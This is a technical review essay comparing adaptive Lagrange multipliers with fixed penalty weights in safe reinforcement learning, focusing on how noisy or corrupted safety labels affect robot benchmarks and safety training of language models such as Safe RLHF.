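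This comparison puts the fixed penalty at a disadvantage because nobody tuned its weight for each task. It does show the risk of reusing one weight across tasks. The weight of 1 was far too low for box pushing, but in a task where a humanoid robot must stay below a speed limit, it held the cost at 1.5 or less and left most of the allowance unused.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar spread. In five environments, the researchers looked for the largest fixed weight that kept the average reward above 75% of what it was without a penalty. That weight was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in two.

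The ordinary multiplier's weakness in CRAX was low reward, and two other methods had the best safe reward far more often. One of them, P3O, raises a penalty after violations and lowers it otherwise. It had the best safe reward in eight settings but stayed within the limit in only 71% of settings.

In some cases, general training settings affected reward more than the safety method did. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened the limit on how far each update can change the policy, the ordinary multiplier's reward on the box-pushing task rose from 25 to 81, while its cost stayed close to 25. Differences in reward between methods are therefore weak evidence about the safety design.

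Final scores also don't show what happens during training. On the easiest level, PID violated the limit less than the ordinary multiplier on every task where either method violated it. On the humanoid speed task, both exceeded the limit during training but satisfied it at the end. That difference would matter to someone training a physical robot.

### Learning rates and large penalties

With a moving multiplier, the designer chooses a learning rate (the step size η in the multiplier's update) instead of a weight. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that higher learning rates made the multiplier oscillate and could sharply reduce performance. The problem was worst when a neural network set a separate multiplier for each situation. They recommend a learning rate far below the policy's, and used one 30 times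 lower in their own experiments.

*CSPO* (2026) reports that the ordinary multiplier is similarly sensitive to its settings. Higher learning rates produced larger swings in cost. A high starting value often made policies too cautious, and a low one could lead to long periods of constraint violation.

Tomilin and colleagues found a smaller effect. On their goal task, a tenfold increase in the learning rate left the cost between 24.5 and 25.0 and the reward at about 34. On a robot-arm task, the same increase reduced the reward from 56.8 to 40.6 and raised the cost from 24.0 to 28.3. They ran each setting three times, and a separate check showed that the 95% confidence interval with three runs extends about 40% on either side of the average, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

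The two sets of results are compatible. Averages taken at the end of long training can look stable even when individual learning curves swing widely, and CRAX allows much more training than most earlier studies. Noisy labels would probably make the learning rate matter more, since a higher rate amplifies the noise.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a penalty that needs little tuning. It has a constant weight κ but applies only to predicted cost above an allowance δ, so the policy maximises:

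predicted reward − κ·max(0, predicted cost − δ)

Once κ was large enough, the learning curves were almost identical, and a value of 5 worked well across tasks. This is because, in theory, κ only has to be at least as large as the highest multiplier the task requires. Raising it further doesn't change the best policy, because a policy within the allowance incurs no penalty. By contrast, raising the weight of an ordinary fixed penalty always pushes the policy towards more caution.

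On a task where a four-legged robot must obey a speed limit, 5% of steps were unsafe with this penalty alone, compared with 27% with an ordinary multiplier and 1% with a separate multiplier for each situation. With Zhang and colleagues' full method, which also corrects each action before the robot takes it, 0.6% of steps were unsafe.

This penalty has a fixed weight, so it cannot oscillate as a multiplier does. But it compares measured cost with an allowance, so label errors should shift its solution as they do under a separate constraint. In the first car example, with half of all violations unreported, a penalty of this kind with κ = 5 leads to a true cost of 0.40, the same as under the moving multiplier. The constraint's response to biased labels therefore comes from comparing measured cost with a limit and does not require a moving weight.

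### Unsafe episodes and very strict limits

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022, *Sauté RL*) ran policies from five training runs for 100 episodes each to measure how often single episodes exceed a limit on average cost. On several tasks, policies trained with an adjusting multiplier met the limit on average, but many single episodes exceeded it.

On a double-pendulum task, the policies had low costs from some starting positions and high costs from others. In the worst episodes, they behaved much like policies trained without a cost limit. The PID rule made training more stable but gave similar final results, because it enforces the same limit on average cost.

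Sootla and colleagues' alternative gives the policy its remaining allowance as an input and applies a large fixed penalty once the allowance runs out. In their tests, nearly all episodes stayed within the limit. The method did less well on the newer tasks in CRAX, where its average cost was within the limit in only 6 of the 24 settings and the result depended heavily on one tuning parameter.

Very strict limits cause a different problem. When Zhang and colleagues set the limit to zero on a task where a cart balances a pole, the methods with an ordinary multiplier failed to improve and still exceeded that limit. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, lowered the limit from the usual 25 to 0 on box-pushing tasks. They report that the multiplier methods could not earn a reasonable reward because training was unstable.

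One possible cause is the multiplier's update rule. Costs are never negative, so when the limit is zero, the measured cost can't fall below it. The multiplier can therefore rise but never fall, and every accident during early exploration permanently increases the penalty. False alarms would also increase it permanently.

### What the measured curves imply about wrong labels

None of these experiments corrupted the labels, so the estimates below are inferences from results with correct ones.

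An offset error is the easiest case, because under a separate constraint it has the same effect as changing the limit. On the goal task, the ordinary multiplier earned a reward of 6.6 at a cost of 9.1 and 22.8 at a cost of 25.5, a gain of about one unit of reward per unit of cost. If the labels read 5 too high at a limit of 25, the robot would lose about 5 units of reward, or a fifth of the total. On the circle task, the same error would reduce reward very little. PID earned 46.1 at a cost of 23.4, and a fixed weight earned 45.2 at a cost of 4.8.

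A small error in the measured cost therefore reduces reward a lot where the curve is steep and only a little where it is flat. But if the labels are 5 too low, the true cost can rise by 5 on either task.

Tomilin and colleagues in effect tested larger offsets by training the ordinary multiplier with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. Labels that overcount by a constant amount should therefore reduce reward more than labels that undercount by the same amount would increase it.

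The same data can be used to estimate the effect of unreported violations. These weaken a fixed weight in proportion to the share that goes unreported. Spoor and colleagues trained agents on each task with two selected weights, so the result at the lower weight indicates what would happen if underreporting reduced the higher weight to that level. For the constraint, the true cost is again the limit divided by the share of violations reported. The table starts from the stricter limit on each task.

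| Task | Limit | Share of violations reported | True cost under the fixed weight | True cost under the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 10 | 49% | 25 | 20 |
| Button | 10 | 54% | 14 | 18 |
| Push | 10 | 33% | 28 | 31 |
| Walker | 25 | 45% | 410 | 56 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 46% | 284 | 54 |
| Ant | 25 | 48% | 506 | 52 |

The two designs are about equally fragile on the navigation tasks. On the velocity tasks, the fixed-weight design loses far more safety, because halving the weight moves the policy from almost no speeding to a great deal. These comparisons are rough because the number of safety violations varied widely between runs.

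They also assume that the designer sets the penalty's scale using correct labels and then leaves it fixed. Spoor and colleagues' code instead rescales the cost gradient throughout training to match the reward gradient. If the labels halved every cost, this rescaling would double the halved cost gradient, and the fixed-weight policy would not change. The constraint would still let the true cost rise to twice the limit. This implementation detail can therefore reverse which design is more fragile to scale errors. If reports went missing at random, the rescaling would cancel less of the error, because the extra noise makes the cost gradient look larger than it is and so reduces its weight.

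## What happens in experiments that corrupt the safety labels on purpose?

The robot benchmarks used correct labels. Other researchers have added errors to the labels, but they nearly always tested only one design at a time. Several also measured how well a model fitted the labels, which is a poor guide to how safely the trained system behaves.

### Flipped labels behind a learned constraint

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) study tasks where the cost is not specified. In their method, PbCRL, a labeller compares two runs of a robot, chooses the safer one and marks each as safe or unsafe. PbCRL fits a cost model to these answers, sets the limit at a learned cost of zero and trains the policy with a multiplier that changes during training. In the robot and driving experiments, the labeller is a program with access to the true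 cost.

Researchers tested robustness by flipping 5, 10 and 30% of the preference labels in a navigation task and a driving task. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the learned and true cost distributions, which is roughly how far the learned costs would have to move to match the true ones. Their table also includes a standard Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two runs' scores into the probability that a labeller prefers one run to the other.

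| Labels flipped | Navigation, PbCRL | Navigation, standard model | Driving, PbCRL | Driving, standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

When 30% of the labels are flipped, PbCRL's distance grows fivefold in navigation but only 1.6-fold in driving. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller increase in driving to lane lines and vehicle spacing, which restrict the possible costs more tightly.

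They report neither the true cost nor the reward of policies trained on flipped labels. The distance can't replace these measurements because it doesn't show whether a policy is unsafe or too cautious. In tests with correct labels on the same navigation task, where the cost limit was 20, they varied a setting that raises the learned cost of unsafe runs. One value gave a distance of 33.5 and a true cost of 27.5, a clear violation of the limit. Another gave a similar distance of 29.1 but a true cost of 16.5, which is more cautious than the limit requires.

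The tests with correct labels show that a poorly fitted cost model can make a separate constraint too loose or too strict. On a button-pressing task, the policy trained on the standard model had a learned cost of −0.5, within the learned-cost limit of 0, but its true cost was 50.8, above the limit of 40. PbCRL's true cost was 37.5, although its cost model was slightly less accurate (80% against 82%). On the navigation task, a third method overestimated costs. Its learned cost stayed at 89.5 when the true cost was 8.2, and the robot earned a reward of 5.8 instead of the 23.5 it could earn with exact costs.

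Li and colleagues attribute the underestimation to how the true costs are distributed. One collision often leads to others, so a few runs have extremely high costs. The standard model learns which runs are worse but predicts costs that are too low for these extreme runs, which makes its average prediction too low.

Random flips can add to this compression. In an invented example, nine runs in ten have a learned cost of −1 and the tenth has +9, so the average is 0, exactly at the limit. If 10% of the safe/unsafe labels flip, a model that fits the flipped labels perfectly will score the runs at about −0.78 and +2.2. The average drops to −0.48, and training lets the policy take more risk. In the car example, flipping labels on individual trips had the opposite effect, because false alarms used up the allowance. Whether flipped labels make the policy riskier or more cautious therefore depends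 on what the labels mark and how a model converts them into costs.

*TraCeS* (2025) learns a separate constraint from labels that judge only whole runs, without knowing the cost limit. With up to 10% label noise, the true cost stayed near or below the limit on every task and reward fell slightly. At 20%, the true cost rose modestly on some tasks.

This is the best evidence so far that a separate constraint can tolerate flipped labels, but part of the tolerance comes from a built-in margin. The method applies its limit to a cautious lower estimate of the chance that a run is acceptable. Noisy labels make the predictions vary more, which lowers the estimate and makes the policy more careful. An ordinary multiplier that works from raw labels has no such margin.

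### Noisy safety labels in a single reward

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested language models trained on a single reward. They converted the harm-severity ratings in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset into binary labels, kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest. The chance of a flip varied by answer, based on scores from a model trained on clean labels. They then fitted reward models to the noisy labels, trained two language models to maximise the rewards, and scored the safety of the language models' answers on three benchmarks.

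| Language model | Reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No correction | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-8B | CleanRM | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | No correction | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | CleanRM | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

CleanRM corrects the loss, the number that measures how badly the reward model fits a label. If 10% of labels flip in each direction, the corrected loss for a "good" label is 1.125 times the ordinary loss for "good" minus 0.125 times the loss for "bad". Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss under correct labels. CleanRM estimates the error rates for each answer with a second network, which it trains to make the corrected labels resemble clean labels on similar answers.

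Much of CleanRM's gain comes from estimating a separate error rate for each answer. The uncorrected reward model explained 65% of the variation in the true labels, a correction with one error rate for all answers explained 69%, and CleanRM explained 80%. Equal error rates shrink the differences between answers but preserve their order, whereas unequal rates can reverse it. For example, suppose careful judges would approve answer A 90% of the time and answer B 70% of the time. If labels for A flip 30% of the time and labels for B flip 5% of the time, A gets a good label 66% of the time and B gets one 68% of the time, so training favours B even though it is the worse answer.

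The language-model results do not include a run trained entirely on clean labels, so they show how much safety the correction recovered but not how much the noise had removed. The experiment also does not directly test a fixed penalty, which trades safety against another goal, because the reward came only from the safety labels.

Better reward models do not always make the trained system much safer. In a related paper, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested SelectiveRM, which ignores labels that conflict with those on similar answers. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it cut the reward model's squared error by 36%, but Qwen2.5-7B's HarmBench score rose only from 0.727 to 0.745. In the CleanRM experiments, SelectiveRM cut the error by 34%, and Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.665 to 0.727. The two sets of experiments used different language models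 and added noise differently, so the cause of the larger gain is unclear.

*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) reports win rates on clean validation data for training methods that learn from comparisons between answers. The win rate of direct preference optimisation, a common method that needs no separate reward model, fell markedly as the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 40%. The most robust method used an outside reward model that had not been trained on the flipped labels, so its advantage came partly from cleaner information.

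### Noise that leaves the ranking intact

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that reward models' safety judgements can survive a surprising amount of random noise in the training ratings. They trained the models on general comparisons between answers, which people had rated on a seven-step scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced some ratings with random ones and measured how often the models picked the better answer on a clean benchmark, where guessing gives 50%.

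| Ratings replaced at random | Accuracy on safety questions | Average over all categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.7% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 88.5% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 87.8% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 74.3% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 48.0% | 53.2% |

The result is less surprising because a random rating can still favour the better answer. Three of the seven steps favour each answer and one is a tie. If half of the ratings are random, about 71% still favour the better answer and 21% favour the worse one. If 75% are random, the split is 57% to 32%. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety questions hold up better than others because their signal is clearer. Moving every rating one step up or down also did little damage, and safety accuracy stayed at 85.3%.

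No policy was trained on these reward models, and the corrupted ratings were general preferences rather than dedicated safety labels. Accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores, which random noise damages least. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports a similar pattern for several datasets, including the one released with Safe RLHF. Reward-model accuracy hardly changed until 30 to 40% of the labels were flipped, but on the one dataset where confidence was examined, the models' predictions moved towards 50%.

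This loss of confidence could greatly weaken a fixed penalty. Suppose labellers would call one answer more harmful than another 95% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.94 in a Bradley–Terry model. If 30% of the labels flip, the share drops to 68% and the gap to 0.75. The model still ranks the two answers correctly, but a penalty with the same weight has only about a quarter of its intended effect. High ranking accuracy under noise is therefore weak evidence that a fixed penalty will stay safe. A moving multiplier can rise to make up for smaller gaps, as long as the labels still put the limit in the right place.

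### Errors that the model can reproduce

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied mathematics problems in which a program rewards the model for matching a reference answer. Earlier work had found only small losses from training on reference answers that were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked these answers and found that at least 16% were correct. After they removed the correct ones, training on wrong answers gave 8 to 10% lower accuracy than training on correct answers. The loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when 10% were wrong to 9.8% when all were.

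The model being trained had generated the wrong references itself, so it could easily reproduce them. On the wrong data, it earned 149% more reward and explored less than on the correct data. The equivalent in safety training would be a labeller who approves the kinds of unsafe behaviour the policy already leans toward, which is more like a blind spot than random label flips.

Zhu and Kang also tested a correction that used the true error rate, and it did not help consistently. The correction assumes that errors are equally likely on every question, which was false for these data. CleanRM avoids that assumption and has some clean labels to learn from. This may explain why it did better, although the tasks and algorithms also differ.

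Errors made by people were harmful too. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 training examples for the task of turning questions into database queries. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

### Why these results cannot be ranked

The table compares the main experiments. None of them includes a penalty with a fixed weight.

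| Experiment | Safety or task signal | Labels corrupted | Outcome under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PbCRL, Li and colleagues | Separate constraint, moving multiplier | Preferences between robot or driving runs | Distance between learned and true costs |
| *TraCeS* | Separate constraint | Judgements of whole runs | True cost and reward |
| CleanRM, Pan and colleagues | Single reward for safety | Two-way labels on answers | Reward-model error and safety of the language model |
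| Ordinal ratings, Afsharrad and colleagues | Reward model only | General preferences on seven steps | Accuracy on clean comparisons |
| Wrong references, Zhu and Kang | Single reward for correctness | Reference answers | Accuracy on mathematics and database queries |

The outcomes have different units with no conversion between them, so a fivefold increase in the Wasserstein distance could correspond to a larger or smaller loss of safety than a drop of 0.1 on HarmBench.

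The same noise rate can have very different effects on different kinds of labels. Flipping 10% of comparison labels leaves nine in ten correct, and a model can learn the right order from them. But a robot task may have 1,000 steps per episode and a limit of 25 unsafe steps. Flipping 10% of the step labels would mark nearly 100 safe steps as unsafe in each episode, about four times the limit, so no policy could meet it.

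No published experiment appears to compare the two designs on the same deliberately corrupted safety labels. *OSIL* (2026), which trains policies from recorded behaviour, comes close by comparing an adaptive penalty weight with fixed weights on the same learned cost model. On one task, where a robot circles a track, the adaptive weight was sensitive to its settings but consistently gave safer policies than the fixed weight. The cost model contained natural errors, but nobody added errors or varied their size. *Safe RLHF* also compares an adaptive multiplier with fixed weights, without deliberately corrupting the labels.

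The OSIL tests also show that one task is too few, because the same kind of model error can have different effects on different tasks. Replacing the learned cost model with the true cost improved performance on the circle task. On a goal-reaching task and a button-pressing task, the learned model already gave low-cost policies but reduced reward.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A robot simulator would be a good place to start because it records the true cost. Researchers could generate correct labels with the benchmark's cost function, as *Certified Safety Curation* does, and then corrupt a copy for training. They would use the original labels only to measure the true violation and to tune one of the penalties.

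Every method should use the same learning algorithm and receive labels corrupted by the same rule. The comparison needs to include a multiplier that adjusts during training, a fixed penalty tuned on clean labels, and a fixed penalty tuned on the corrupted labels.

The penalty tuned on clean labels represents a sensor that fails after the designer has chosen the weight, while the one tuned on bad labels represents labels that were wrong from the start. In the first car example, when half of the violations go unreported, the penalty tuned on clean labels loses more safety than the moving multiplier. Tuning it on the bad labels would raise its weight from 1.6 to 2.4 and make the true cost the same as under the multiplier.

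Comparing the multiplier with the penalty tuned on corrupted labels would therefore isolate the effect of changing the weight during training. Comparing the multiplier with the penalty tuned on clean labels would show whether adapting to bad labels helps or hurts.

Researchers could create the label errors as follows:

| Error | How to create it | Suggested rates |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | Add or subtract a constant cost per episode | 20, 50 and 120% of the limit |
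| Scale | Delete violations at random | 10, 30 and 60% |
| Flips | Exchange safe and unsafe labels on individual steps | 0.5, 1 and 2% |
| Blind spot | Delete one kind of violation, such as contact with pillars | 30, 60 and 100% of that kind |

The flip rates are low enough to keep the limit attainable. With a limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, the earlier formula predicts that a 1% flip rate lowers the true cost under the constraint to about 15, and a 2% rate to about 5. The blind-spot tests also need a control that deletes the same number of violations at random. Any extra damage from the blind spot would then show that the policy had learned to exploit it. Researchers should check the corrupted labels against the originals, because errors in earlier "wrong" data led to mistaken conclusions in the studies that Zhu and Kang examined.

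The tasks should include some where the theory predicts that the constraint is more fragile and some where it predicts the opposite. Good candidates are the circle task, where reward levels off early, and one of the velocity tasks. Each task needs at least two cost limits. The multiplier's step size should stay at the value chosen on clean labels. The code should not rescale the cost gradient, because rescaling can hide a scale error when the penalty is fixed.

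The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary. With the spread that Spoor and colleagues found on HalfCheetah at a limit of 400, each method would need about 88 runs for a difference of 100 in average cost to equal two standard errors. On the goal task with a limit of 10, ten runs per method would be enough to detect a difference of 4.

With three tasks, two limits, 20 runs per setting and a search for the penalty weights, the experiment would take roughly 9,600 runs. If each run used as much computing as in the study by Spoor and colleagues, the total would be about 220,000 processor core-hours, nearly four times what they used. Tasks as variable as HalfCheetah would need more runs.

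The main outcome should be the true violation, reported with the share of runs that exceed the limit and the reward lost. If the multiplier leads to larger true violations than the penalty tuned on the same corrupted labels, changing the weight during training makes the system more fragile. If the two lead to equal violations but both do worse than the penalty tuned on clean labels, the damage comes from using bad labels to enforce the limit, and a steadier multiplier would not fix it.

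## Does separation help when people label the answers of language models?

A robot simulator records the true harm of every action, but people have to judge the harm in a language model's answer, and they often disagree. *Safe RLHF* documents one such case in detail, although its models date from 2023 and are small by current standards. Developers can separate safety from helpfulness in the labels, in the models fitted to them and in the optimisation, and each separation affects label errors differently.

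### Asking two questions instead of one

In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the two answers in each pair separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. As a test, workers also gave a single overall preference between answers from the first round of training.

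Workers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on overall preference. The overall question is harder because workers must also decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety. Suppose one answer to a dangerous request is a polite refusal and the other gives thorough instructions. Two workers can agree that the refusal is safer and the instructions are more helpful, but still disagree about which answer is better overall.

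The gap matters more than it may seem, because two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. If each worker independently picks the wrong answer with probability e, two workers agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 61.65% then implies an error rate of about 26%, and 66.53% implies about 21%. On this rough estimate, asking separate questions removed nearly a fifth of the errors, but workers still got about one safety comparison in five wrong.

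Researchers also inspected a tenth of the labels. They approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall ones. The first figure is high partly because researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they sampled. Separation also took extra work. Workers could find the two questions hard to keep apart, so the researchers wrote two guides with examples. The researchers also gave about 200 candidates an entrance test and kept only 70.

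Asking about safety separately therefore reduces the label noise that could make a separate constraint fragile. But a fixed penalty benefits just as much, because it can use the same labels. High agreement between workers also doesn't rule out errors they share. If a kind of harm falls outside the 14 categories, careful workers will all wrongly mark it safe.

### Why the cost model needs a zero point

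The reward model in Safe RLHF is a Bradley–Terry model that learns only from comparisons, so only the differences between its scores matter, and adding 10 to every score changes nothing. This is harmless for a reward, but a cost limit of zero has no meaning if the same number can be added to every cost.

The cost model therefore also learns from the safe and unsafe marks. For a pair in which workers judged answer a to be more harmful than answer b, its loss is:

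−log σ(C_a − C_b) − log σ(s_a·C_a) − log σ(s_b·C_b)

C is the cost score, and s is +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a score into a probability. Training lowers the loss, so the ranking term, which contains both scores, pushes a's score above b's. The label terms push the scores of answers marked unsafe above zero and the scores of those marked safe below it.

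*Safe RLHF* explains the label terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe. On this reading, a score of 0 means an answer is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and a score of −3 means it has about a 5% chance of being unsafe.

The table gives the share of held-out human labels that each cost model matched.

| Cost model | More harmful answer of a pair | Safe or unsafe |
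|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Trained on all rounds | 70.44% | 85.83% |

The drop in the last column after round 1 may come from harder data, because researchers began adding prompts designed to break the current model. The workers' errors also limit how high the ranking accuracies can be. If workers pick the wrong answer 21% of the time, even a perfect cost model would match only 79% of their choices.

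The zero point was about right on the evaluation prompts. Human raters marked 53.08% of the starting model's answers as harmful, and the cost scores of that model's answers fell almost evenly on either side of zero. After three rounds of training, raters marked 2.45% of answers as harmful.

Safe RLHF limits the average cost score rather than the share of harmful answers. The limit was 0 in round 1 and −3 in rounds 2 and 3. Ten answers average −3 if they all score −3, but also if nine score −5 and one harmful answer scores +15. So if a cost model gives refusals extremely low scores, a few refusals can offset a very harmful answer.

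### Can ranking push safe answers above zero?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the ranking term can overpower the label terms. When workers compare two safe answers, the ranking term raises the score of the slightly worse one. Comparisons also increase faster than safety labels, since k answers give k(k − 1)/2 pairs but only k labels.

Their example has a very safe answer with a fixed score of −0.9 and a slightly worse answer, also labelled safe, with score x. With N comparisons between them and K labels, the part of the loss that depends on x is:

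−N·log σ(x + 0.9) − K·log σ(−x)

This is smallest where K·σ(x) = N·(1 − σ(x + 0.9)). Five answers give ten comparisons, so N/K = 2 and x is about 0.1, which means the model scores a safe answer as unsafe.

However, the example does not match the loss stated in *Safe RLHF*. That loss includes the safety labels of both answers in every pair, so if an answer appears in ten comparisons, its label is also counted ten times. With N = K, the solution is x = −0.45, and the safe answer stays below zero.

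Adding more answers does not change this, provided the model can give each answer its own score. If the highest-scoring safe answer has a positive score, training lowers that score until it is no longer positive. In a pair with another safe answer, the ranking term can push the score up with a strength of at most one half, while the answer's label pushes it down with a strength of more than one half. Pairs with unsafe answers only push it further down, as long as workers rank the unsafe answer as more harmful.

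A real cost model cannot do that, because every answer's score depends on the same parameters. Pandit and colleagues found evidence that the zero point goes wrong in practice. They applied the Safe RLHF cost model to 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF language model. It classified only 94 as safe, and human experts confirmed 86 of these. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model classified 786 of the answers as safe, and the experts confirmed 714. The Safe RLHF cost model must therefore have flagged at least 628 safe answers as unsafe.

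The evaluation also used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless questions that contain alarming words. Human judges gave the answers a score of 0.89, but the Safe RLHF cost model gave the same answers only 0.07.

These results are hard to reconcile with an accuracy of about 85% on the original test data. The prompts differed, and a zero point that suits one set of answers may not suit another. This is a risk for a constraint because training changes the answers that the cost model scores.

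Most of the error seems to be in the level of the scores. In one example, the cost model scored a refusal 0.70 even though it called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". If a refusal scores above zero, the language model cannot meet a limit of zero on that prompt even by refusing. If this happens on most prompts, no policy can meet the limit, and the multiplier keeps rising, as it did for the car whose sensor read 0.25 too high.

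With a fixed penalty, any part of the error that is the same for every answer would have no effect, but the rest would. Pandit and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms to particular words, which raise the scores of only some safe answers. In their five-answer example, the gap between the two safe answers is 1.0, compared with 0.45 when every pair repeats the labels. A fixed penalty would therefore discourage the slightly worse answer about twice as strongly.

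An overly strict cost model does not guarantee a safe language model either. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, the Safe RLHF model gave 22 safe answers and Pandit and colleagues' model gave 106. But they judged safety with their own cost model, which they had also used to train their language model.

The method fits the cost model only to safe and unsafe labels, using 2,500 curated examples, and replaces the multiplier with a rectified penalty that applies only to cost above the limit. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, its win rate against Safe RLHF was 59.5% on harmlessness and 54.4% on helpfulness, counting ties as half a win.

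*Safe RLHF* had found the opposite about cost models. Using a plain safety classifier's output as the cost improved harmlessness much less than the joint loss did. The curated examples may explain the difference, because they include safe answers that contain sensitive terms. Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model and the penalty together, and they leave measuring the separate effects to future work.

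### An adjusting multiplier against seven fixed weights

The multiplier in Safe RLHF changes by a percentage at each update:

λ ← λ·exp(αλ·(average cost − limit))

In round 1, α was 0.01. If the average cost is 2 above the limit, a multiplier of 1 rises by about 2%, but a multiplier of 0.1 rises by only 0.2%. A small multiplier therefore rises slowly if answers become more harmful. The average cost is a moving average of the cost model's scores, which smooths out some of the noise in individual scores.

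*Safe RLHF* compares this method with fixed penalties weighted at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness for helpfulness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the answers less than the adjusting multiplier did.

Both methods used the same labels and the same fitted reward and cost models. But nobody varied the errors in the cost model, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more sensitive to them. It also covers only one language model, which has seven billion parameters.

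In theory, a suitable fixed weight should have done as well. Training also penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point, and this leaves only one best policy for each weight. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use this fact to calibrate a weight without retraining the language model. For an answer y with reward r(y) and cost c(y), the best policy has the probability:

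π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β)

Here π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The average cost under this policy never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the smallest weight λ that meets the limit. For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the search gave λ = 0.6.

Chittepu and colleagues used this weight to choose the best of several sampled answers. Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness in their tests with the Llama model. But they did not train a model with the calibrated weight, so it is unclear whether the adjustment itself gave Safe RLHF its advantage.

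The earlier result may have occurred because the best fixed weight lay between the seven available, or because changing the weight during training helps the model learn. A difference in the formulas could also explain why the highest weights did badly. Safe RLHF divides the combined reward and cost by 1 + λ, where λ is the multiplier, but keeps the penalty for moving away from the starting model at the same strength. The stated formula for the fixed weights does not divide by 1 plus the weight. If those runs used the usual penalty, it would have been about 50 times weaker relative to reward and cost at a weight of 100 than at a multiplier of 100, which would have let the model drift far more easily. At a weight of 1 there would have been no difference.

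Another problem with using GPT-4 as the judge is that it may not rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Chittepu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for separate reward and cost models. They conclude that it tends to merge both into a single judgement of quality. The larger GPT-4 may do this less, but the harmlessness instructions printed in *Safe RLHF* encourage it. Under those instructions, harmless answers that follow the user's instructions get higher scores, and answers that are already safe should also be more helpful. A cautious answer could therefore lose on harmlessness because it was less helpful, which would put the models trained with high fixed weights at a disadvantage. Human raters broadly agreed with GPT-4 about the models from the three training rounds, but they did not rate the fixed-weight models.

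### When one multiplier changes every other weight

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and measures how many standard deviations each answer's reward is above or below the group average. This avoids the need for a critic but complicates the use of multipliers.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compare two ways of using GRPO with several constraints. The obvious way is to combine the reward and costs into one score and then normalise it within each group. If S is the combined score, the weight on each normalised cost is then:

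λ_k·σ_k/σ_S

Here σ_k is the standard deviation of cost k within the group, and σ_S is that of the combined score. Raising any multiplier usually changes σ_S, which changes the weight on every other part. Their alternative is to normalise the reward and each cost separately before combining them, so the weight on each normalised cost is just λ_k.

Suppose a chatbot's reward has a standard deviation of 1, its privacy cost has one of 0.1 and its medical-advice cost has one of 0.5, and the three are uncorrelated. The table shows the weight on each normalised part when the multiplier for medical advice rises from 1 to 4 and the other weights stay at 1.

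| Part | Combine first, multiplier 1 | Combine first, multiplier 4 | Normalise first, multiplier 1 | Normalise first, multiplier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| Privacy | 0.09 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| Medical advice | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1 | 4 |

When training combines the parts first, the higher medical multiplier halves the weights on both reward and privacy in this group, so the ratio between them stays the same. But the amount of variation in medical answers differs between groups, so these weights shrink in some groups and hardly change in others. This alters the balance across the whole batch.

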